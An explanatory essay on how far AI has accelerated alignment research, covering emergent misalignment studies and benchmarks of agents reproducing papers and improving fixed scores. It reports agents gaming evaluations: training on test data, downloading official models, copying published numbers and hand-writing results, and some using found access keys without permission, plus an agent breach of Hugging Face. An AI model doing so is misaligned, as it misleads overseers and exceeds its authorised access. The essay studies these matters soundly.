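# Reproducing Known Results and Finding New Framings in Alignment Research: Which Has AI Accelerated?

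## Two kinds of alignment research and how to tell them apart

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Most of it today is experimental. Researchers train a language model in a particular way, ask it questions, score the answers and debate what the scores mean. Some is closer to philosophy or strategy, such as describing how a future system could go wrong before anyone can build it.

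Alignment researchers use AI as a tool as well as studying it. Assistants write and debug code, generate training data and grade answers. Agents, which are models that can run programs and act over many steps, carry out longer parts of an experiment. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments without step-by-step human direction.

AI may help with some parts of alignment research more than others. In one kind, researchers work toward a goal that someone has already set, such as reproducing a published result, running it on bigger models or raising a score. In the other kind, they decide what the goal should be, by naming a failure, choosing a measure or posing a question.

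### Five grades of research work

Most projects fall somewhere between those two extremes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, sorts fields by how people evaluate the work. In "number go up" domains, a clear metric is enough. In normal science, people must also judge whether an experiment was well conducted and what its result means, but they can run another experiment to find out. In conceptual research, they think, argue and come to a view, and can't test afterwards whether they were right. A finer scale, based also on what the researcher starts with, has five grades.

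| Grade | Given at the start | What the researcher must supply | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproducing a result | The paper, its code and data, the published numbers | A working set-up, computing power, debugging | Anyone who can compare two numbers, often a program |
| 2. Replicating and scaling it | The claim and the general method | A new implementation, new data or new models, with suitable controls | A program for the numbers, a specialist for whether the new test is fair |
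| 3. Improving a fixed score | A score that someone else chose and a program can compute | A method that improves it | A program, ideally on data the researcher never saw |
| 4. Answering an open-ended question | Someone else's question, with no program to score the answer | Hypotheses, experiments, an interpretation | Experts, who may disagree, with the help of further experiments |
| 5. Problem formulation | The broad aim of the field, sometimes an odd observation | The question, the concept or the measure itself | Experts' judgement at first, and later the experience of those who build on it |

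Reproduction here uses the original code and data, while replication uses a new implementation, new data or a new model, though papers in the field often use the two words interchangeably. Problem formulation produces a framing, which is the question, concept or measure that later work adopts. Reproducing, replicating and improving a score all have a fixed goal, while problem formulation sets the goal. Open-ended questions fall in between because the question is fixed but the criteria for a good answer are not. The scale does not rank difficulty or worth, since reproducing a large training run can be very hard and a new framing can be worthless.

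### Emergent misalignment, from accident to mitigation

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The short history of research on it includes work of all five grades, starting with problem formulation.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, first reported the effect in February 2025. Betley told Quanta Magazine it was a "totally accidental finding" (*The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). For an earlier project on whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training, the team had fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code. The dataset held 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning. According to Quanta, the team asked the resulting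 model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100 and got 15, then asked it to rate its own alignment and got 40. The commentary *on emergent misalignment* quotes Betley as reasoning that, because models had so far described their learned behaviour pretty well, this one might really be misaligned. The model refused to give a napalm recipe, but when asked innocuous questions about AI and humans or about what to do when bored, it recommended enslaving humanity and taking expired medication.

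Nobody had given the team this question, and turning those strange answers into a framing took further work. The team coined the name and ran controls, which showed that training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. They also chose to measure how often the model gave misaligned answers. After the insecure-code training, GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, did so 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Before publishing, as Evans recounts in *on emergent misalignment*, the team showed researchers a long list of possible results with the real ones among them, and the researchers rated the real ones highly surprising.

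Reproducing the result took far less invention. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) again trained GPT-4o on insecure code and saw misalignment rise on all six of their tests, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception. They knew from the original paper which model to train, what to train it on, and what to expect. They did replace the original tests with broader ones, which moves their work a step towards replication.

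Other groups reproduced the effect with new data and in much smaller models. Researchers at Imperial College London replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme-sports tips, and Quanta Magazine reports that their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that follow-up work induced the effect in models of only 0.5 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and only two showed the effect in both runs, both larger than 200 billion parameters. The training data explains much of the difference from the small-model results, since all 12 models scored as misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice instead.

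Once researchers could measure misalignment, they could try to reduce it. Kaczér and colleagues compared five ways of letting a model learn from the bad data without becoming broadly misaligned. They measured the share of misaligned answers to 24 questions, made by putting eight of the original questions in three formats each. A second model judged the answers, counting one as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The two best methods cut the rate by an average of 96.6% and 94.3% in a 7-billion-parameter model. The first adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. The second mixes in a small amount of benign data, using examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign a much lower probability than an aligned model does. The first method has a serious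 drawback. When the team trained a small model on mathematics by reinforcement learning (training by reward), accuracy rose from 66% to 91%, but with the "evil" direction added, it stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on how strongly the direction was added.

The original paper left open why emergent misalignment happens. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI investigated this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. From 2.1 million features they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, turned each one up and down, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest normally responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned,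 and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in models that had learned it. Their explanation is that a model picks up many personas in its initial training on text, and that narrow bad data strengthens a malicious one.

That is a good answer with causal evidence behind it, but no program could have marked it correct. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list it beside two rival accounts, one based on the intent that the training data implies and the other on properties of the training process itself. They conclude that nobody can yet test the accounts against each other because each rests on different code, data and models.

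### Where the border blurs

A new method is easy to mistake for a new framing. Kaczér and colleagues devised an inventive way to select data, but the effect they aimed to prevent and the metric they tried to lower came from the earlier paper. A workable test is whether the work would lead later researchers to ask a different question or report a different metric. Better data selection alone would not do either.

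By that test, some mitigation work does count as a new framing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three remedies: mixing benign data into the bad data, training on benign data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. All three worked on the standard questions. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mix. They also retested the original control, in which users request insecure code for educational purposes. In 2025 it had appeared not to cause misalignment, but GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers when the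 prompts resembled the training context.

Anyone who now reports a cure has to say whether it still works when such cues are present. That applies to the 94.3% reduction too, since it comes from a refined version of mixing in benign data. However, Dubiński and colleagues tested plain mixing, and on other models. Even this framing had forerunners. The paper that presents it credits an earlier group with a near-identical term and points to one case in the original 2025 paper.

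Replications also produce new problems, most often when part of the original result doesn't replicate. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, and most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared. Anyone who reports rapid realignment therefore has a new variable to control for, the length of the answers. But the result comes from one model and mainly one dataset, and it does not overturn Wang and colleagues' finding that 120 examples of secure code cut GPT-4o's misalignment from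 17.7% to 0.1%.

Schreiber and Goldstein went furthest in turning a replication into a reinterpretation. In their insecure-code experiments, the model usually learned the coding task first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task skill, so their title recasts the effect as overtraining. The case is much weaker for medical advice, where misalignment came early and no stopping point both avoided it and kept 90% of the skill. Their test questions concern harm and safety, which reckless medical advice bears on directly, so some of the misalignment they measured may simply be what the model was trained to do. Domingues and colleagues would count only misbehaviour on prompts and content outside the training subject. Choosing between these definitions is problem formulation, even though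 it arises within what looks like a routine check on other models.

### Does alignment have settled problems and methods?

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "normal science" for work inside a paradigm, where a community agrees on which problems matter and what counts as solving one. People often call alignment pre-paradigmatic because it has no such agreement yet. Carlsmith supplies some of the evidence. The field is young, with few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to give feedback, and those experts disagree about which existing research is any good. In his experience, some people think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters and others think it is basically irrelevant. It would be strange to find physicists this far apart on what sort of work counts. Part of the difficulty is that some alignment proposals concern systems nobody has built, so they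 can't be tested yet.

Carlsmith also presents the opposing view. Much alignment research looks to him like ordinary empirical science, about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics, which humanity has a decent record of evaluating. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build AI systems that match top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. Research on emergent misalignment fits this view well. Within two years of the first paper, the field had shared datasets, questions and scoring thresholds, as well as competing explanations.

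The measure the field agreed on so quickly was not very good, though. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original team picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure after the fact, because they showed interesting behaviour. The 48 questions fixed in advance gave about 6%. Most later studies kept the original scoring method anyway, with question sets ranging from about fifty down to fewer than ten. In November 2026 Domingues and colleagues proposed a replacement benchmark, EMERGE, which has 3,202 test items and reports eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. Across eight open models and 13 training datasets, they found models with nearly the same overall rate but very different mixtures of bad behaviour. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so any single profile is unreliable. Wang and colleagues had already seen such differences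 in 2025, however, and the single rate stayed in use after their study.

Problem formulation matters in practice because every replication and every improved score has the faults of the measure it uses, and as experiments become easier to run, more work will have the same faults. If Carlsmith's optimism is right, AI that speeds up only fixed-goal work could still help the field make a lot of progress, though he expects the full path to safe superintelligence to require new concepts and threat models that nobody can test straight away. If the pre-paradigmatic view is right, the field needs these much sooner, and a good part of the extra output will answer questions that the field later drops.

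### Three meanings of acceleration

"AI has accelerated alignment research" can mean that AI can do some research task, that it saves researchers time on that task, or that the field as a whole advances faster. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Capability is the easiest to establish. One test is to give an agent the insecure-code dataset and the original scripts, and check whether it reproduces the published rate. The papers on emergent misalignment already record many smaller tasks that models can do. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training data. Domingues and colleagues used GPT-5 to label test items by subject, then reviewed every label themselves. Schreiber and Goldstein disclose that a Claude model graded the answers. They also say that language models helped draft test prompts, refine the prose and find inconsistent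 numbers, but they don't mention help with choosing the question.

None of this measures how many hours the models saved. A researcher has to set up the task, then check and repair the output, and might never have done the task by hand. An agent that reruns an experiment nobody needed has shown a capability but saved no time. Time savings are usually expressed as a speed-up, meaning how many times faster people complete the work with AI than without it. A speed-up is meaningful only when the work it refers to is specified.

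Speeding up one stage of research advances the field faster only if the time saved goes to whatever was holding the field back. If agents had made replicating the insecure-code experiment nearly effortless in March 2025, the pattern across model sizes that Schreiber and Goldstein published in May 2026 could plausibly have emerged within weeks. Faster replication would not have revealed conditional misalignment. The models with diluted training data appeared aligned on the standard questions, and would have kept appearing so however often those questions were rerun, until someone thought to ask for the answer as a Python string.

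## Studies of AI agents reproducing published papers

Reproduction is one of the easiest research skills to test because the right answer is already published. Researchers have been testing AI agents on it since 2024, mostly with papers from general machine learning, medicine and the social sciences, so the results are only indirect evidence about alignment research.

### How the tests work

Designers of such tests have to decide what to give the agent, how to split a paper into items small enough to mark, and who should mark them. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the easiest version because it gives agents nearly everything, including the original code and data. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) withholds the code, so agents have to write their own. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and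 colleagues) also withholds the paper, and gives agents only its data and a description of its method. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, the newest of the four tests, which gives an agent a paper with one results figure blacked out and an hour to recreate the figure.

| Test | What the agent receives | What it must produce | Who or what grades it |
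|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level (Siegel and colleagues) | Code, data and a README file | Answers to questions about the code's output | A program, using three earlier runs by people |
| 48 social-science papers (Kohler and colleagues) | Data, a methods description, empty results tables | New code that fills the tables | A program, cell by cell |
| PaperBench (Starace and colleagues) | The paper and clarifications from its authors | New code that reruns all the experiments | A model, using a rubric that the paper's authors helped to write |
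| Replica (Falck and colleagues) | The paper without one figure | The figure, from a smaller experiment if necessary | A model, using a rubric that another model wrote |

Only CORE-Bench tests reproduction in the strict sense. In the other three, the agent writes new code, so they test replication, although Kohler and colleagues call theirs reproduction because it uses the original data.

PaperBench has the most elaborate marking scheme. For each of 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, Starace and colleagues spent weeks with one of the original authors on a rubric in the form of a tree. The root is the replication of the paper's main contributions, the branches break this down into experiments and their parts, and the leaves are single pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 of them in all. Some leaves concern the code, some whether it ran, and some whether the result matched. Each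 branch gets the weighted average of the items directly below it:

score of a branch = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of an item and wᵢ is its weight. If a paper has two contributions with weights 3 and 1, and an agent meets half of the first and all of the second, the paper's score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%. An expert needs tens of hours to mark one attempt, so a language model does it for about $66. The model's marks had an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with human marks on the same requirements. A perfect F1 score is 1, and random marking gets 0.49.

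Kohler and colleagues took the most care to keep the published results from the agents. In their early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them, so they had one model extract the method from each paper, without any numbers, and gave a second model empty copies of the tables. A program grades each cell from A (within 2% of the published number) to E (the wrong sign, or more than 60% off), with F for a missing value.

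### Rerunning published code

The best-known figure on reproduction comes from *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark reports that the top score on the hardest CORE-Bench tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. He counts this among the signs that AI may build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

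Clark's end point of 95.5% holds up, but better models account for only part of the rise. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025), a post by one of the benchmark's authors, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark team's own scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. With Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, it scored 78%. The team then found that its grading had been too strict on eight of the 45 tasks, and that a ninth was impossible because a dataset was no longer online. After the team regraded by hand, Opus 4.5 had solved 42 of 44 tasks, or 95.5%. Of the 74-point rise, about 20 points came from better models on the old scaffold, 36 from the new scaffold and the rest from fairer grading.

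Those shares apply only to Opus 4.5. The earlier Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in the old scaffold. But GPT-5 scored 26.7% in the old scaffold, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), and later scored 84.6% in OpenAI's Codex on a corrected version of the benchmark. Some of the apparent leap at the end of 2025 was probably ability that models already had but the earlier set-up did not bring out.

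Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made that corrected version in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They read the agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as an answer already in a file supplied with the code. After they repaired or removed these tasks and added ten more, scores stayed near the maximum. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, using the same scaffold that had limited Opus 4.5's score. On 19 further tasks, most of them from physics, engineering and economics, two of the twelve agents tested solved everything. Agents can therefore rerun published code, and do so cheaply. The original Opus 4.5 run cost $87.16, or just under $2 a task, according to the leaderboard's page on *Claude Code*.

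The skill involved is mostly software repair, which is tedious for a researcher and often takes a good part of a day. In one task, a training script crashed because the path to the working folder exceeded the operating system's 108-byte limit for a certain kind of connection. Several agents worked this out, switched off the parallel loading that needed the connection, and got the right answer. Nadgir and colleagues found that targeted fixes like this succeeded 95% of the time, while agents that gave up on the original code and rewrote it succeeded 68% of the time. The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where different runs had tried both approaches, so task difficulty probably doesn't explain it.

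CORE-Bench, however, leaves out some of the hardest parts of reproducing a paper. Its papers come from Code Ocean, a site for sharing runnable research code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that this biases the sample towards projects that already work. Kapoor adds that the team kept only code that ran in under 45 minutes and asked agents to reproduce selected results instead of whole papers.

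Nadgir and colleagues also measured time saved, which benchmark scores don't measure. Five of them, all with data-science degrees, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, half from machine learning and half from social science. They made 50 attempts, working either alone or with GPT-5.4 in Codex by random assignment. The papers were not filtered for working code.

Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 solo attempts ran into the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did everything after start-up by itself, and the ratio doesn't include whatever else a person could have done in that time.

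The study had only five participants, all of them its own authors, and they had no independent check on whether a reproduction was correct, so some of the fast sessions may have ended in a wrong number. Users also can't rely on an agent to flag its doubtful results. In a separate set of CORE-Bench runs, agents were right 93% of the time but on average gave themselves a 32% chance of being right, and their confidence predicted failures no better than chance.

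### Rebuilding an experiment from the paper

Agents initially scored much lower when they had to write the code themselves. In April 2025 the best agent on PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also paid machine-learning PhDs and PhD students to attempt some of the papers, with three people working on each, and counted the best attempt at each paper. On three papers, the people reached 41.4% after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6%. The model led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score hardly moved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The people could use AI assistants, so their work was not purely human. A 12-hour run with o1 cost about $400 per paper.

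That gap has since closed. With a model release in August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, published scores of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. Qwen's previous model had scored 64.8%. The human score covers only three papers, but a difference this large leaves little doubt that current agents can do most of the engineering in a typical machine-learning paper from 2024. The scores are averages of partial credit, much of it for writing and running the right code, so 93% does not mean that 93% of the papers replicate. *PRBench* (2026) applies a stricter rule to physics papers, counting a run as a success only if it scores above 0.9 on every dimension.

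Kohler and colleagues used older models, but their scoring didn't depend on anyone's judgement. They tested agents on 48 papers from economics and political science, and human reviewers had already confirmed that the original code reproduced the results. Seven combinations of model and scaffold got the sign of a regression coefficient right 78% to 91% of the time when they produced a value for it. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, produced estimates inside the original 95% confidence interval more than 80% of the time and within 2% of the published number 43% of the time. It took 35 minutes per paper and was also the most expensive, at $7.54, while the cheapest cost $0.93. On average, agents produced no value for about 18% of coefficients.

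Some of the failures were not the agents' fault. Kohler and colleagues had a model compare the original code with the agent's and trace each mismatch to its source. The most common source was an incomplete or incorrect description of the method in the paper, followed by mistakes by the agent. One paper left out how its data recorded political party. Claude Opus 4.6 assumed that the code for Democrats was 100, while GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200. Stronger agents had fewer failures of this kind because they guessed what was intended more often. A model did the tracing, so the share attributed to each source is approximate, but the examples are clear, and a human replicator with the same materials would also have had to guess.

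Falck and colleagues, at a company called Inherent, tried to train this sort of judgement directly. Their 310 Replica tasks come from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and in AI for science. The agent has a seventh of one graphics processor, so it usually has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the paper's claim. They used reinforcement learning on 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter open model, to direct a far larger coding agent. With GPT-5.5 as its coding agent, Faraday outscored both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 working alone on 73% of the machine-learning tasks. Those were its training tasks, so a fairer figure is the 60% it achieved on science papers not used in its training. Its average lead on those papers was a modest 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

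Falck and colleagues argue that replication is a first step towards original research, because filling in what a paper leaves out takes the same skills as designing an experiment. To test this, they had Claude Opus 4.8 invent 20 variants of existing tasks, each with either a new dataset or a new claim to test, and Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. The argument is plausible for experimental design, and many researchers do start by replicating others' work. But the tasks still gave Faraday the claim to test, and the team had not checked whether the grading model agreed with human experts on such variants.

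### Matching a number and testing a claim

An agent can match a published number without running the experiment behind it. In one CORE-Bench run, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because of a broken link. It searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition. If it had picked the right condition, a program that compares two numbers would have marked the answer correct.

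A subtler case from Replica involves Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring the game Minecraft. The figure to be recreated shows whether those skills transfer to crafting tasks the agent has not seen. Claude's best attempt wrote the skills into the library by hand, including ones that solved the target tasks, so the program had nothing left to learn. Faraday ran the learning phase before testing transfer. Falck and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in the runs where Faraday had its largest leads. Because they chose runs by the size of that lead, their finding doesn't show how often ordinary coding agents do this.

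An agent can also match a published number by remembering it. Almost every paper in PaperBench has code online, and Starace and colleagues expected this to inflate the scores of later models, though probably not of those they tested in 2025. Falck and colleagues found that all their agents did worse on more recent papers. They suggest that the training data contain less about those papers, but also that recent experiments are bigger and harder to scale down. Kohler and colleagues tested for memory more directly, with five papers from before the models' training cutoff and five from after, and found no significant difference, though ten papers is a small sample. Still, none of the original code in their main set was in Python, the language the agents used, so remembering it would have helped less. Memory probably contributes something to the scores on famous machine-learning papers and much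 less to those on social-science tables.

When a model grades the attempts because a program can't, the score also depends on that model. Falck and colleagues compared their judge with human experts using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. τ was 0.30 between two human experts, 0.19 between the judge and a human, and 0.66 between two runs of the judge. Without ties, a τ of 0.19 means that the judge and a human put a pair of attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team chose tasks on which their judge and a simpler one disagreed, so agreement should be better on ordinary tasks. But Faraday was trained on this judge's scores and GPT-5.5 and Claude were not, which gives Faraday an advantage that may have little to do with good replication. Human experts did prefer Faraday in 29 of 41 comparisons, but these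 were all cases where the judge's scores already showed a strong lead. No one has yet compared the agents using human rankings on a random sample.

Letting the agent define the items it is graded on raises a similar problem. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent turned each paper's claims into targets and then had to show evidence for every one. Across twelve runs on four papers, the agent matched all 158 targets, but different runs split the same paper into different targets.

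Even an exact match, obtained honestly, shows only that the authors reported what their code produced. Judging whether a paper's main findings stand is more useful for checking science, and agents have been worse at it. *PaperRepro* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that graded reproducibility from 1 to 4 on a benchmark of 112 social-science cases, with access to the original code and data. It gave the right grade 50.9% of the time, and 33.3% on the hardest cases, where random guessing would get 25%. These results are from March 2026, and newer models would probably do better. Kohler and colleagues had no such cases, because they chose only papers already known to reproduce. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with 39 tasks in which the agent has to test a claim on new data that it finds itself.

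### Alignment and interpretability papers

There are few published cases of agents reproducing alignment or interpretability results. PaperBench includes one clear example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, which studies how a common method of preference training affects toxic output. The paper counts for a twentieth of the overall score, so an agent could score zero on it and still average 93%. The replications of emergent misalignment are not further examples, because people designed and ran them.

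The closest thing to a full replication reproduced an incident rather than a paper. After OpenAI's agents breached the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) elicited similar misbehaviour from publicly available models by hand, then showed that an auditing agent with a large computing budget could do it too (*OpenAI-HuggingFace*). People had already identified the behaviours and described them to the agent in general terms. Agents also rebuild published alignment methods while doing other work. In *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic had agents look for ways to reduce sycophancy, and 98% of their proposals used the same published technique.

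With so few direct cases, the estimate for alignment has to come from neighbouring fields. A typical alignment experiment is a machine-learning experiment, often with public code and a small dataset. An agent that can repair a broken training script in a cardiology project can repair one that fine-tunes a model on insecure code. For work that starts from existing code, the twofold speed-up that Nadgir and colleagues measured is a reasonable first guess. Rebuilding from the paper alone is likely to go less well. In Replica, language-model papers were among the hardest, and recent papers were harder than old ones. Most alignment papers are both recent and about language models. They also leave many details open to the kind of guess that went wrong with the party codes. An agent that chose its own questions for measuring emergent misalignment, or its own threshold for a misaligned answer, could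 get a very different rate even if its code had no errors.

Alignment researchers also often need a replication attempt to be able to fail. Schreiber and Goldstein's findings included ten models in which they could not consistently produce emergent misalignment with insecure code. In a benchmark built from results known to reproduce, an agent that reported these ten failures would lose marks for each. Such a benchmark could also reward a false result. An agent that reran the first scripts of Rao and colleagues, from before they controlled for answer length, would have matched the numbers and earned full marks for reproducing a rapid realignment that mostly had not occurred.

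## Benchmarks that ask agents to improve a fixed score

In a fixed-score task, the designer supplies a working program, a budget of time or computing power, a number to improve, and a scorer that computes the number automatically. The agent edits the program, runs it, checks the number and tries again. An agent reproducing a paper can stop once its numbers match the published ones, but here there is no published answer to match, and the agent can keep improving its score until the budget runs out. Grading takes little effort because nobody has to read the agent's code or follow its reasoning.

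The first well-known tests of this kind date from 2024. OpenAI's MLE-bench used 75 old contests from the data-science site Kaggle. RE-Bench, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, had seven research-engineering problems. Agents scored higher than human experts after two hours but lower after eight. In some newer tests, agents work for more than a week.

### Ten hours to post-train a model

Post-training turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant. Developers use this stage to teach a model what to help with and what to refuse, so testing post-training skill comes close to everyday alignment work. *Teaching AI to Improve AI*, from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, describes PostTrainBench, in which Ben Rank, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues give an agent a small base model and ten hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The agent can search the web, build its own training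 data and use any method. The researchers then score the model on standard tests of mathematics, coding, scientific reasoning, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correctly formatted requests to other software).

The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions, which the models' developers had post-trained themselves. The official versions serve as the benchmark's human comparison, but it is an uneven one because the developers weren't limited to ten hours on one processor. The agents, however, knew which tests they would face. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for the official version, but Google had to produce a model for general use. Much stronger agents have come out since GPT-5.1 Codex Max was released about a year ago, so a current agent would probably score higher than 23.2%.

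Some agents cheated by training on the test data, or by downloading the official version of the model instead of training their own. Others found access keys for commercial models and used them without permission to generate training data. Training on the test data raises the score without improving the model, and someone who looked only at the score would not notice.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Validation loss is the model's average error in predicting text it hasn't trained on. The main track measures training time in minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Another track counts training steps and lets competitors change little besides the optimiser and related settings. The optimiser is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights.

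Agents have already beaten people on the step-counting track. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), a post by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs on the company's idle processors. Both models beat the best human result of 2,990 steps, and Opus got down to 2,930. But the agents struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused on what other competitors had submitted.

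For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, the company therefore cut off the internet. It ran 18 models, 153 runs in all, with eight H200 processors for each run. Agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that something better existed. The human record by then was 2,600, though that was still a claim awaiting acceptance. Prime Intellect scored each run by how much of the gap it closed:

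share of gap closed = (3,290 − agent's best) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 564 steps of the 690-step gap, or 81.7%. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% in about three days, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9% in six. GPT-5.5, which had beaten the human record in May, closed only 8.1%. It had about one day this time instead of two weeks, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but a good part of its May success probably came from building on ideas people had published.

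The exact ranking is less reliable than the overall results. Two runs of the same model typically finished 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect usually started three runs and continued only the most promising one. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps after one day, and most of its final 194-step lead came later, in a run three times as long. Both models still stayed ahead of the others when Prime Intellect compared them at equal budgets of time, experiments or output.

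Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and the better ones got more out of them by running better experiments. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high figure for how much the loss varies by chance from run to run. The agents measured this variation themselves in 62 of about 100 runs, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad result, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

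These habits go beyond blind trial and error, and they would be useful in alignment research, where emergent misalignment can appear with one random seed and not with another. But none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was because of the contest or the models.

### Deep and shallow improvements

The speedrun's long public history lets us compare the kinds of ideas that people and agents contribute. METR (2026) classified all 77 main-track records set between May 2024 and March 2026 by how non-obvious the idea was. One researcher did the classification with help from Claude Code. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over that period.

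| Depth | What qualifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimiser |
| Deep | A novel idea, or an unexpected use of one from another area | Giving each layer extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases during training |
| Shallow | Using a library or adjusting a setting | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch |

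Muon shows what a deep change involves. At each training step, an optimiser computes an update for every matrix of weights. These updates tend to be strong in a few directions and weak in all the others. Muon evens them out by repeatedly applying a polynomial to the update's singular values, which measure its strength in each direction:

x → ax + bx³ + cx⁵

With suitable values of a, b and c, a few repetitions bring the singular values close to 1, so the update has about the same strength in every direction. Muon cut training time by 21%, and developers later used it for much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Adjusting the previous optimiser's settings would never have led to Muon.

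The agents in Prime Intellect's August runs started from a program that already contained Muon, so the 81.7% measures how well Fable 5 could refine a human breakthrough, not whether it could have made one. Some of the agents' refinements were quite sophisticated. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, built a small simulation to find better values for the coefficients a, b and c. The new coefficients narrowed the range of the singular values from 0.68–1.13 to 0.999–1.001. But when Kimi K3 tested the new coefficients in real training, the loss was slightly higher, at 3.28895 instead of 3.28684, and it revised its hypothesis.

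The contest's official history credits four of the 77 records jointly to a person and an AI agent. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. Two of them cut training time by only about 1% each. In another, an agent called Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR warns against concluding much from four cases, since recent human records picked at random look much the same. Nobody has disclosed how closely people directed these agents or how many attempts failed.

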